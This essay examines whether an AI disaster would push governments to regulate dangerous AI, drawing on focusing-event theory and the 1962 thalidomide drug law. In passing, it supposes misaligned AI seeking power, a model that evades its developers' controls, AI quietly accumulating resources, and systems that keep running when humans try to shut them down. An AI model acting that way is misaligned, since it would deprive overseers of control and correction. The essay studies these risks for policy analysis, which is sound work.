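# Would a disaster make governments stop dangerous AI? Focusing events and crisis-driven regulation

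## The argument that governments act once a danger is visible

Governments have passed many safety laws in the months or years after a disaster. Congress rewrote American drug law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. American nuclear regulators tightened their rules after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and aviation authorities have changed their requirements after many major crashes. Political scientists call such disasters focusing events, meaning sudden, rare and harmful events that draw attention to a problem and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about whether an AI disaster would have the same effect. The answer affects whether they should work now on designing good rules or on getting any rules passed at all.

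The systems in dispute are general-purpose AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, uses that term for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable of these at a given time. Lawmakers need a more precise threshold. Two American bills, one in Utah and one in Congress, set it at 10^26 computing operations used to train a model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

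A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, yet it may look perfectly good. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out a six-step argument for catastrophe. One step is that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that are "still superficially attractive to deploy". In later steps, some of the misaligned systems seek power over humans, and humanity then loses control for good.

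Checking for misalignment is hard because developers train AI models instead of designing them part by part. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares contrast this with spaceflight. NASA's engineers could trace the Apollo 1 fire of 1967 to probable causes such as a worn wire beside a leaky coolant line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI company whose model misbehaves retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, and never finds the cause. A system is unverifiable, as the term is used here, when nobody can establish before its release that it is safe.

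A warning shot is an event short of irreversible catastrophe that reveals a larger danger to come. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists some candidates: a small-scale disaster, an AI system that slowly accumulates resources on its own, and an AI system that attempts a misaligned action and fails. An event can be a warning shot even if nobody heeds it, so a worrying laboratory result can qualify without becoming a focusing event.

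### Why many expect governments to stand aside

Deployment pessimism is the view that governments would not stop the deployment of AI systems whose safety nobody can verify, even if they knew the risk. Its supporters can point to commercial and military rivalry, the industry's influence, uncertain evidence, and slow lawmaking.

Rivalry is probably the most serious of these. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* reports that President Trump has presented AI as a contest that the United States wins or loses, and has favoured letting companies regulate themselves while the country keeps its lead over China. Armed forces have their own reasons to continue with AI. An estimated 80,000 American personnel use the Maven Smart System, which applies AI to sensor data to speed up targeting. *Warning shots for AI existential risk will society answer*, a 2026 essay, argues that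 a rival with equal tools would strengthen the American wish to lead.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic model of the AI race, gives a reason why fear of disaster alone need not slow developers down. In simplified form, a developer compares leading, which wins the prize but carries the expected harm of a disaster, with following, which wins almost nothing because the leader takes nearly everything, and still carries the expected harm of a disaster caused by the rival. The harm cancels out of the comparison, so a developer that comes to fear disaster more has no new reason to hold back, and has a reason to hurry if it trusts its own system more than the rival's.

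This result assumes that nobody outside the race changes the payoffs. A government can change them by imposing liability on both developers, and the model allows for that. The result is therefore a better argument for pessimism about rival states, which have no government over them, than about rival companies in one country.

The evidence on industry influence is mixed. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut and asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it. The industry lost again in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The White House has been a more effective opponent in at least one case. Broadband Breakfast reports that Utah's frontier AI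 bill cleared a House committee without dissent but failed in the state Senate after the administration wrote that it was "categorically opposed".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a dilemma that arises because AI capabilities grow quickly while evidence about risks comes slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. People who want to delay regulation can also exploit the uncertainty. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for "evidence-based policy" served to delay regulation.

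Finally, lawmaking is slow compared with AI development. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026, when Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected to a proposed three-year block on state rules, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

A disaster would affect some of these four obstacles more than others. It could settle much of the uncertainty in a day and push a stalled bill to a vote, but it would do less to reduce rivalry with China.

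### The countercase in five premises

Some people argue that governments will act decisively once a danger becomes visible, so their inaction now doesn't mean they will remain inactive. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued for much of this view in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), though he expects rules to tighten as capabilities grow, with or without a disaster. Google's chief executive has argued that humanity becomes more likely to rally as the risk rises, according to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?* Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, thinks an AI "Chernobyl" might force governments to pay attention, according to Khaama Press's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027*. Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic, as is a Financial Times column, *It’s clear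 we won’t regulate AI for safety’s sake*.

In its strongest form the countercase has five premises:

1. Inaction before a disaster is normal, and it is poor evidence of what governments will do afterwards.
2. Salient disasters have repeatedly produced strict rules over the opposition of the industry concerned.
3. AI will cause a salient disaster before it causes an irreversible one.
4. Governments will aim their response at the right danger.
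5. The response will come in time.

Premise 1 removes a reason for pessimism but doesn't give a reason for confidence, and whether it holds depends on why governments are passive. Barnett complains that many stories about AI risk rest on an "assumption of an inattentive humanity". If governments are passive only because they aren't paying attention, a disaster will change that. But a government may also be passive because it has considered the matter and decided to carry on. The officials who wrote to Utah, for example, were objecting to a particular bill. If most passivity is deliberate, premise 1 is false, and behaviour before a disaster does predict behaviour after it, because the reasons for carrying on will still be there.

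Without premise 2, the countercase has no historical support. Thalidomide and Three Mile Island come to mind partly because the rules changed afterwards, so a fair test must also count disasters after which the rules did not change. Yudkowsky and Soares offer COVID-19 as an example, since even the possibility that a laboratory leak had started the pandemic did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. The premise could also have been true in the past but no longer hold. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* raises this doubt. Its author once assumed that a warning shot would alert politicians to the danger, but now wonders whether societies can still recognise one, given the state of their news and information.

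Premise 3 has no counterpart in the older cases. After a drug scandal, a reactor accident or an air crash, the legislature still exists and can pass a law. If the first great AI disaster leaves nobody able to respond, the record of other industries is no help.

The premise can also fail for lack of attribution, when no one can convince governments of what caused a harm and who is responsible. Suppose someone uses an AI model to design a pathogen that causes a pandemic. *Warning shots for AI existential risk will society answer* describes how hard it would be to show the model's part, since the work might be spread over several accounts and the provider might have kept no record. Millions could die without the public learning that AI was involved.

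If premise 4 is false, governments respond with strict, enforceable law, but the main danger remains. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist attack with an AI-designed bioweapon, after which AI companies argue that the real problem was who used the AI, and that the companies must hurry to build better defences. Barnett, who disagrees with them about most of this, also worries more about badly aimed rules than about missing ones. His example is the US copyright act of 1998, which made it illegal to bypass digital locks even when the copying itself didn't infringe copyright. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that once some aspect of AI becomes a hot political issue, public moods drive the politics and the merits of a policy count for less, which makes badly aimed rules more likely.

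The American midterm elections of November 2026 fit that description fairly well. Voters approved more than 40 ballot measures limiting data centres, and 56% said in one exit poll that AI and data centres had counted heavily in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Much of this strong reaction to AI concerned electricity, water and land. Blocking a data centre may slow the industry a little, but it does not get any AI model tested.

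Premise 5 of the countercase requires that, after a disaster, a rule take effect before a harm that nobody can undo. Drugs and aircraft set no definite deadline of this kind, so a law that took several years was still effective. With AI, nobody knows how much time governments would have, and a severe disaster might delay the rule. A pandemic, for instance, could absorb a government's attention for a year or more while companies kept training new models.

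The conclusion depends on premises 2 to 5 all being true, so it is less certain than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a chance of about 41%. These numbers are only illustrative, but confidence in the countercase requires near-certainty about each premise.

Even if the countercase fails, deployment pessimism could still be wrong, because governments might act before any disaster. *Warning shots a theory*, a 2026 essay, argues that they may, because an AI catastrophe would threaten politicians personally and most earlier hazards did not. It compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments understood before the first detonation. The comparison gives the argument only limited support, since governments responded to that knowledge by building the bomb.

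### Doing something, binding companies, and halting systems

The claim that governments "will act" can mean any of three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

They may mean that governments will do something, which is already true and took no disaster. Barnett could list President Biden's executive order on AI safety, a British summit and congressional hearings, all from 2023. Much of this left companies free to do as they liked, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In November 2026, members of the House of Representatives from both parties started an AI safety caucus to help Congress respond quickly when AI systems malfunction (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but a caucus cannot order a company to do anything.

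People who make this argument may mean that governments will adopt binding rules, which are statutes, regulations or orders that a government can enforce against a company, unlike pledges, guidelines or voluntary accords. Barnett gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt, before 2035, AI safety regulations with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. Rules like these may do a great deal of good, but a company might comply with all of them and still release a system that nobody can verify.

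Or they may mean that governments will halt unverifiable systems. Deployment pessimists deny only this claim of the three, so they can accept Barnett's forecast in full. Most of the famous disasters are evidence about whether governments adopt binding rules in general, which is a weaker claim.

Crowell & Moring describe several bills, before Congress or in preparation in November 2026, that would allow or require a halt. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or deployment of a frontier model if the Secretary finds "an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists, and would forbid the release of superintelligent systems.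 Its definition of superintelligence includes the capacity to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. None of these bills was law, and Lau and colleagues report that one of the FRONTIER Act's two lead sponsors was rewriting it, possibly without the other's support.

The proposals differ in who has to prove what, which may decide whether a system can be used when nobody can verify its safety. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, a model stays in use until an official finds that it is dangerous. Hinton wants regulation closer to that of the Food and Drug Administration, with developers required to show before release that a model's benefits outweigh its harms, according to Khaama Press. If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, an official may never have grounds to find it dangerous, so it would stay on the market under the FRONTIER Act, while Hinton's rule would keep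 it off.

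## How a disaster is supposed to change policy

Judging whether an AI disaster would lead to a law requires knowing how drug scandals and reactor accidents have done so. Political scientists have described the steps, and their accounts are mostly compatible. An event draws attention, organised groups take up the issue, lawmakers put it on their agenda, and someone supplies a proposal that they can pass before attention fades. The process can stop at any of these steps.

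### From the event to the agenda

John Kingdon popularized the term "focusing event" in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a book about how subjects come to the attention of the US government. He used it loosely, for disasters and crises but also for symbols that suddenly catch on and the personal experiences of policymakers. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, recommends limiting the term to disasters and crises, because only they happen at a definite time and place.

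Birkland's earlier book *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, defines a focusing event as a rare event that causes harm or suggests possible harm. The event must affect a particular community, which may be a place or a group of people with a common interest. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at the same time, which rules out some serious events. If an AI company discovered that a model had evaded its controls, told officials privately, and informed the public three months later, the event would not qualify. The company would also have had those three months to prepare its account.

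Birkland calls events that meet the conditions "potential" focusing events, since nobody knows how much attention an event will attract until afterwards. He looks for effects over the following two years. The number of deaths, the value of the damage and the number of people at risk may all affect how much attention an event gets. Concentrated harm also attracts more attention, so an air crash gets more notice than scattered car accidents, although flying is safer than driving. Pictures draw attention too. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, broadcasters could show oil-covered animals in what many thought of as pristine wilderness. Kingdon added that people may dismiss one event as a fluke but see a trend in two. The anthrax attacks that came within weeks of the September 11, 2001 attacks made both more unsettling.

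Attention alone doesn't produce a law. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field, and that they can mobilize interest groups. Some groups try to widen the dispute, while others try to contain it. After the Exxon Valdez spill, environmental groups appeared before congressional committees more often than before and named particular spills. Oil company representatives appeared less often and discussed oil spills as a general problem.

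The nuclear industry behaved differently after Three Mile Island and was quite willing to testify. Birkland's explanation is that nuclear policy was already polarised, and that the accident had done no visible damage, so the industry could present it as proof that backup safety systems worked. Both sides can therefore use a disaster to argue their case, and an ambiguous one may help the industry.

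A disaster's effect on policy depends partly on whether the field already has an organised community that wants change. Such a community can say what failed, propose a remedy, provide witnesses and keep reporters interested. Without one, officials may be just as alarmed, but they have to work out the causes and remedies themselves while victims are asking for help, and relief payments are the easiest response. AI has both organised campaigners and an organised industry, so the two sides would probably dispute what a disaster meant, as happened after the Alaskan spill.

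### Why someone needs a proposal ready

Kingdon described lawmaking as three streams that run largely independently of one another. The problem stream holds conditions that people have come to see as problems, because of a disaster or a worsening statistic such as the crime rate. The policy stream holds proposals that specialists have developed. The politics stream includes the national mood, changes of government and pressure from organised groups. A policy window is a short period when someone can join all three and attach a workable proposal to a recognised problem while politicians are willing to act.

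A disaster mainly affects the problem stream. It can also change the national mood, but it cannot produce a finished bill. According to Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process*, a proposal has a better chance if it is technically feasible, reasonable in cost, compatible with decision-makers' values and attractive to the public. Specialists may need years to develop such a proposal, and attention often fades before they finish.

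Kingdon therefore gave a large role to policy entrepreneurs, whom he defined as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas" (quoted in Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*). They may be politicians, officials or outsiders. They often have their solution before the problem arises, and they "lie in wait in and around government" for an event to attach it to (quoted in Power to Persuade, *Tips for policy success*). For example, the chief sponsor of the 1962 drug law already had a bill before Congress when the thalidomide scandal broke.

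Congress passed the USA Patriot Act weeks after September 11, which shows how fast a prepared proposal can become law. Birkland describes the act as a bundle of criminal-justice measures, many or most of which the political right had wanted for years. September 11 also shows that a disaster can widen a debate. The hijackers had carried weapons through airport checkpoints and got through cockpit doors that did not lock. Congress addressed both weaknesses, but people also used the attacks to press for better bomb detectors and tighter controls on airport employees. Nearly all of these ideas were older than the attacks.

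So a government's response to a disaster depends heavily on which proposals are already available when it happens. This is a reason to draft AI rules now, even if they currently have no chance of passing. It also gives a reason to doubt premise 4 of the countercase, that governments will aim at the right danger, because the available proposal may address a different problem. After an AI disaster, for example, a bill to limit data centres would be just as available as a bill to test models.

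### Why policy changes little and then a lot

Kingdon's account does not explain why most policies stay nearly the same for years even though problems, proposals and politicians change all the time. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones addressed this in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) with their theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which policy stays stable for long periods and then changes greatly in short bursts.

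Baumgartner and Jones begin with the limits of government attention. The president and the leaders of Congress can take up only a few subjects at a time, so the government leaves most of the hundreds it deals with to small groups of specialists, such as a congressional committee, an agency and the industry it oversees. Sometimes one of these groups controls both how people define an issue and who has access to the institutions that decide it, which Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that a policy monopoly can keep a policy unchanged for a long time.

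A policy monopoly can last despite plenty of evidence against it. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) argues that governments rarely lack information. Scientists, lobbyists, journalists and agencies supply more of it than anyone can use, and the specialists in charge filter out whatever seems irrelevant to their purpose. For example, officials who wanted higher farm output once ignored the environmental effects of pesticides. When a disaster ends the specialists' control of the subject, people who previously had no say gain influence, and most of the new attention is critical.

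Laws are also hard to make, because a bill needs drafting, committee time, votes and allies. These obstacles are part of what political scientists call friction. Suppose a danger grows by one unit a year and ideal rules would tighten at the same rate. A government without friction makes ten small changes in ten years, while one that acts only when the gap reaches ten units does nothing for nine years and then makes a single change of ten. Friction prevents the small adjustments and so makes the eventual change larger. A disaster can bring that change forward by making the gap visible to everyone at once.

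This supports premise 1 of the countercase, about inaction before a disaster. An observer would learn nothing about the second government's tenth year from its nine years of inaction. But in this example, officials would close the gap if it had their attention, so the example does not cover deliberate inaction.

### The evidence from public budgets

Researchers have tested the theory mostly on budgets, because spending is easy to compare across subjects and years. If a government responded to information in proportion, the yearly changes in its spending should roughly follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that arises when many small independent influences add up. If friction and limited attention distort the response, the changes should include more tiny ones and more huge ones than a normal distribution would.

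Suppose we have 10,000 year-to-year changes in programme spending from each of two countries, measured from that country's average change. In the first country, the changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. In the second, 96% of the changes come from quiet years with a standard deviation of 2 points, and 4% come from upheavals with a standard deviation of 23. The second country's variance is 0.96 × 2² + 0.04 × 23² = 25, so its overall standard deviation is also 5, but its changes are typically smaller than the first country's and a few are much larger.

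| Size of the change, up or down | Normal distribution | Quiet years with rare upheavals |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 points | 4,515 | 8,359 |
| 3 to 15 points | 5,458 | 1,435 |
| Over 15 points | 27 | 206 |

The second country has more tiny changes and more enormous ones, but far fewer moderate ones, so its distribution has a high peak and fat tails. It would have about 154 changes of over 20 points, while the normal distribution would have less than one. Statisticians measure this shape by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and the second country's is about 54.

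Real budgets look more like the second country's. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, found that budget changes in many Western democracies follow a power function, in which the frequency of a change falls as a fixed power of its size. If the power is 2, changes twice as large are a quarter as common. The pattern held in presidential and parliamentary systems and at different levels of government. Epp and Baumgartner, in *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*, checked whether quirks of the data could explain the fat tails in the US federal budget, and found that removing those quirks changed the overall shape only slightly.

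A result from Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) is more informative because it bears on the cause. Within each country they studied, kurtosis was higher in institutions where decisions were harder to make, as one would expect if friction produces the pattern.

None of this shows that disasters cause the large changes, since a war, a recession or an election can also change a budget sharply. Spending also differs from binding rules. And a large change can be a cut, so a burst of change in AI policy could as easily remove safety rules as add them.

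### How the window closes

In *Up and down with ecology*, the classic account of how attention fades, Downs (1972) argued that public concern about most American domestic problems follows a five-stage cycle that has little to do with whether the problem is getting better or worse. At first, experts may be worried but the public is not. A dramatic event then brings what he called "alarmed discovery", together with great confidence that someone can solve the problem quickly. Next, people gradually learn what a solution would require, including sacrifices by large groups. Some people then become discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem and some get bored, and a newer problem usually draws attention away. In the last stage, the problem receives only occasional attention, though still more than before the cycle began.

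Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle. These problems generally hurt a minority, usually under 15% of the population, and result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They also do not excite people for long. An AI accident that harmed a few thousand people while millions went on using AI at work would fit this description fairly well. Public attention could last much longer after a catastrophe that hurt most of the population, which would not fit the description.

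Opponents of new rules can use the cycle by delaying. Birkland notes that people who want change must act while the alarm lasts, whereas defenders of existing policy need only hold out until the costs become apparent. After school shootings, the National Rifle Association and its allies have called it wrong to exploit a tragedy for political gain and have warned against hasty decisions. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* lists other ways a window can close. A key official may leave, the problem may seem to have been solved, or reformers may fail to unite behind a single proposal. A voluntary agreement with an industry, for example, could make the problem seem solved.

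Yet Downs observed that the agencies and programmes governments set up during a short period of alarm almost always outlast it, and often have some effect later. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which still existed when he wrote although poverty had faded as a public issue. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) compared public concern with changes in the organisation of the US government, and found that these changes were most frequent during the peak of concern or immediately after it. A law passed before concern fades does not need continued public excitement to stay in force, although its enforcement may suffer.

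### A new law without a lesson

In later work, Birkland separates three results that people easily confuse. The agenda changes when legislators hold more hearings, introduce more bills and hear from more witnesses. Policy changes when a government adopts something new. Learning requires people to work out what went wrong and use that knowledge to prevent a repeat. A disaster can bring any of these without the others.

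After September 11, Congress passed the Patriot Act and created the Department of Homeland Security before the 9/11 Commission had made much headway. The commission did not report until 2004. Birkland adds that its final report criticised the FBI and the CIA more than the lax airport security that had helped the plot succeed.

The shooting at Columbine High School in 1999 had a different result. Journalists and politicians blamed guns, violent entertainment, careless parents and underfunded school programmes. Congress responded with harsher penalties for school shooters and money for school security and violence prevention. It has little power over what films show or how schools are run, and the gun lobby obstructed gun control. Congress largely chose the measures it could pass, regardless of what had caused the shooting.

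Birkland also distinguishes two kinds of learning. Single-loop learning concerns whether existing rules, such as safety standards for oil tankers, work. Double-loop learning concerns whether to continue an activity at all, such as drilling for oil in Alaska and shipping it south. In AI policy, requiring better incident reports would be single-loop learning, while halting systems that nobody can verify would need double-loop learning. Birkland believes that disasters can produce both, but he does not claim that they often do.

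He has become more cautious about learning in general. His earlier books suggested that an event narrows the range of solutions by clarifying the causes of a problem, a view he now calls incomplete at best. More information may leave the causes as disputed as before. Even when an event does clarify them, it can lead to deadlock, because compromise often depends on letting each side interpret the problem in its own way.

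Birkland expects attention to rise after a disaster, the number of proposals to grow at first and then shrink, and similar disasters to lose their effect if they become frequent. The theories also imply that large policy changes are more likely when a proposal is ready and when an organised group is pressing for it. They do not imply that any given disaster will produce a law, or that a law that passes will be good policy.

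The claim that focusing events change policy is circular if people call something a focusing event only after it has changed policy. Birkland's conditions avoid this because an observer can check them without knowing what the government did next. But he admits that researchers tend to study fields where disasters are common, which may bias their choice of cases.

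## Thalidomide and the 1962 drug amendments

People who think that disasters produce regulation often cite American drug law. In 1938, the year after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress first required companies to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, the year thalidomide became a scandal in the United States, it required them to show that drugs worked. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 law, describes a "tragedy narrative" in which public outcry over a dramatic event pushes politicians to regulate. The drug laws fit this narrative only partly, because Congress was already considering a bill both times.

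### The poisonings of 1937

Under the drug law of 1906, a company could sell a new medicine without testing whether it was safe. In September 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a drug that worked well against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance before sending out 633 shipments. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats.

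The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to recover the medicine. Selling a poisonous drug was legal, so the agency seized it for being falsely labeled, because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol and it contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to seize it. The agency and its helpers recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons.

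By then, a bill to replace the 1906 law had spent years in Congress. According to an FDA history, public outcry over the poisonings reshaped the bill's drug provisions and got it passed. President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. Companies now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, but if the agency did nothing for 60 days, the application took effect automatically. Companies did not have to show that the drug worked.

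### A bill about prices

Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, chaired the Senate's subcommittee on antitrust and monopoly. In 1959 he began hearings on the pharmaceutical industry because he thought drugs cost too much. In the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, agency historian John Swann describes how other complaints came up during the hearings. A former drug company executive criticised the industry's advertising, then added that some of its products didn't work.

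The economist Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, explains how the hearings connected this complaint with prices. A company could alter an existing drug slightly, patent the new formula and promote it to doctors with exaggerated claims. Doctors had less reason to be sceptical because they did not pay for the drugs they prescribed, and patients paid far more for the new drug than it was worth. One witness, a former medical director of a drug company, said that all industries have failures but that drug companies "market so many of their failures".

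Kefauver introduced his bill in 1961. It would have shortened drug patents, restricted marketing, required proof that drugs worked and given the FDA more control over trials. He had at first wanted to ban brand names for drugs, according to *The Case for Reforming Drug Naming*. The drug industry, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and some members of Kefauver's own party opposed the bill, and the White House did not support it. By the summer of 1962 it had stalled.

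### Kelsey's refusal

Thalidomide had been on sale as a sedative in West Germany since 1956, and it seemed almost impossible to overdose on. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell it in the United States under the name Kevadon. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had joined the FDA about a month earlier.

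Kelsey thought the evidence consisted more of testimonials than of clinical research, and it lacked data on the effects of long-term use. She returned the application as incomplete before the 60 days ran out. Merrell complained to her superior and threatened to go to the commissioner, but her superiors supported her. Early in 1961 she read in a British medical journal that some patients taking thalidomide had developed nerve damage in their limbs. During the Second World War she had studied how drugs pass from a mother to a fetus, so she also asked Merrell for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

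Meanwhile, doctors in several countries were seeing clusters of babies with hands growing from their shoulders or feet from their hips. In late 1961, a German paediatrician and an Australian gynaecologist independently traced the defects to thalidomide. The drug left the German market at once, and Merrell formally withdrew its American application in March 1962.

Some critics say the United States escaped the disaster by luck. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the FDA learned about the birth defects when everyone else did, and argues that it would probably have approved thalidomide eventually, which may be right. (Its article also repeats a former colleague's story that Kelsey had simply mislaid part of the application, which is hearsay.) But the 1938 law let Kelsey withhold approval because the evidence of safety was inadequate, without having to show that the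 drug was dangerous. She could keep doing so until evidence of harm arrived from families in countries where thalidomide was already on sale.

### From a leak to a law

The discovery had little effect on American politics for more than half a year. Helen Taussig, a paediatric cardiologist at Johns Hopkins, saw affected babies in Europe, described them to Kelsey and a colleague in April 1962, and then told Congress. The *New York Times* and the Associated Press ran a couple of reports, but the press then lost interest, and Kefauver's bill remained stalled.

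Kefauver and his staff then leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to the *Washington Post*. On 15 July 1962 the paper ran Morton Mintz's article about the "heroine" of the FDA on its front page, and the national press then covered the story. In August President Kennedy warned Americans that they might still have thalidomide in their medicine cabinets, and he gave Kelsey a medal at a public ceremony. According to the Cato Institute article, Kennedy went from opposing Kefauver's bill to calling it too weak within a few weeks.

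The pills were in medicine cabinets because of Merrell's clinical trial. *Orphans in the Market* explains that before 1962, a company could give an experimental drug to any number of qualified investigators as long as the drug carried the right label. The FDA had assumed that a few dozen doctors were testing thalidomide, but over 1,000 had given it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, including more than 600 pregnant women.

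Both houses of Congress passed the bill unanimously, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after Mintz's article. The law is known as the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, after Kefauver and Oren Harris, the Arkansas congressman who sponsored it in the House.

Relatively few American children were harmed. Swann gives about 17 cases, of which about 10 came from the trial and the rest from pills parents had brought from abroad. The Cato Institute article counts 12. Worldwide there were probably 8,000 to 10,000 cases or more, and West Germany and Britain also reformed their drug laws, according to EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment*. The United States acted mostly in response to a near miss, and Time's *Medicine* (1962) attributed its action to shock at the disaster and panic that "it might happen here".

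A near miss can be a focusing event under Birkland's definition, which includes events that only suggest possible harm. The definition also requires policymakers and the public to learn of the event at about the same time, and thalidomide fits this condition less well. Officials and some members of Congress knew the facts months before most of the public did, and Kefauver's staff used those months to choose when the public would find out.

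### What the law required

Under the 1938 law, a drug could go on sale unless the FDA objected in time. The 1962 amendments kept it off the market until the FDA approved it, however long that took. This change drew the least attention, but it may be the most important one for the argument about AI. Geoffrey Hinton wants this kind of rule for AI models.

Companies also had to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug had the effects they claimed. The FDA came to interpret this as requiring randomised, double-blind, controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug and neither patients nor doctors know who got it. The requirement also applied to drugs already on sale, and the agency later removed older ones that did not work. Time reported that the FDA could now summarily order an unsafe or ineffective drug off the market, whereas the old law had required a long legal procedure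 and proof of danger.

Only some of these provisions had much to do with thalidomide.

| Provision of the 1962 law | Problem behind it | Would it have helped with thalidomide? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a drug works | Companies sold ineffective drugs at high prices | No, because thalidomide was an effective sedative |
| No sale without FDA approval | Applications took effect if the FDA missed a deadline | Slightly, by removing the deadline Kelsey had to meet |
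| FDA supervision of trials, with animal tests first | Merrell had given an unapproved drug to thousands of people | Yes, by limiting the trial, though the animal tests might have missed the danger |
| Patients' consent to take part in trials | The same trial | Possibly, if some women had refused |
| FDA control of prescription drug advertising | Companies misled doctors | No |

Thalidomide was a failure of safety, and the FDA had been able to refuse unsafe drugs since 1938. The efficacy rule answered a complaint from Kefauver's hearings. The Cato Institute article goes too far in concluding from this that his bill had "almost nothing to do with the thalidomide tragedy", because more than half of the American cases came from a trial that the FDA could not properly supervise, and the law enabled it to supervise such trials.

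The animal tests were a weaker safeguard against a drug like thalidomide. The law required them before any human took a drug, and Time reported that they would include tests on pregnant animals. However, thalidomide does not cause birth defects in pregnant rats or mice, the most common laboratory animals, according to *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*. The drug researchers William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, quoted in the Cato Institute article, think thalidomide could have passed the 1962 requirements as well.

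Kefauver lost most of what he originally wanted because Congress removed most of the provisions meant to increase price competition. Time magazine expected the law to raise some prices by a few cents. The scandal created support for anything that looked like protection against dangerous drugs. That helped the proof-of-efficacy requirement but not the proposal for shorter patents, though both came from the same investigation.

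Congress also expanded the FDA's duties without giving it enough money for the work. Greene and Podolsky (2012), in *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals*, describe the agency that received these powers as "threadbare". An article in Distillations, a history of science magazine, lists the 1962 law among several drug reforms that Congress passed without the funds to carry them out.

### How much the disaster explains

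Carpenter (2010), in *Reputation and power*, a history of the FDA, disputes the idea that catastrophe made American drug law. According to a review in Asterisk by a former FDA employee, he argues that the main cause was the agency and its allies in Congress, who shaped how the public understood both crises. The FDA had helped to draft the reform legislation, and its reputation for competence made Congress willing to trust it with more power. Carpenter calls the *Washington Post* story "a carefully timed leak designed to influence the passage of impending legislation".

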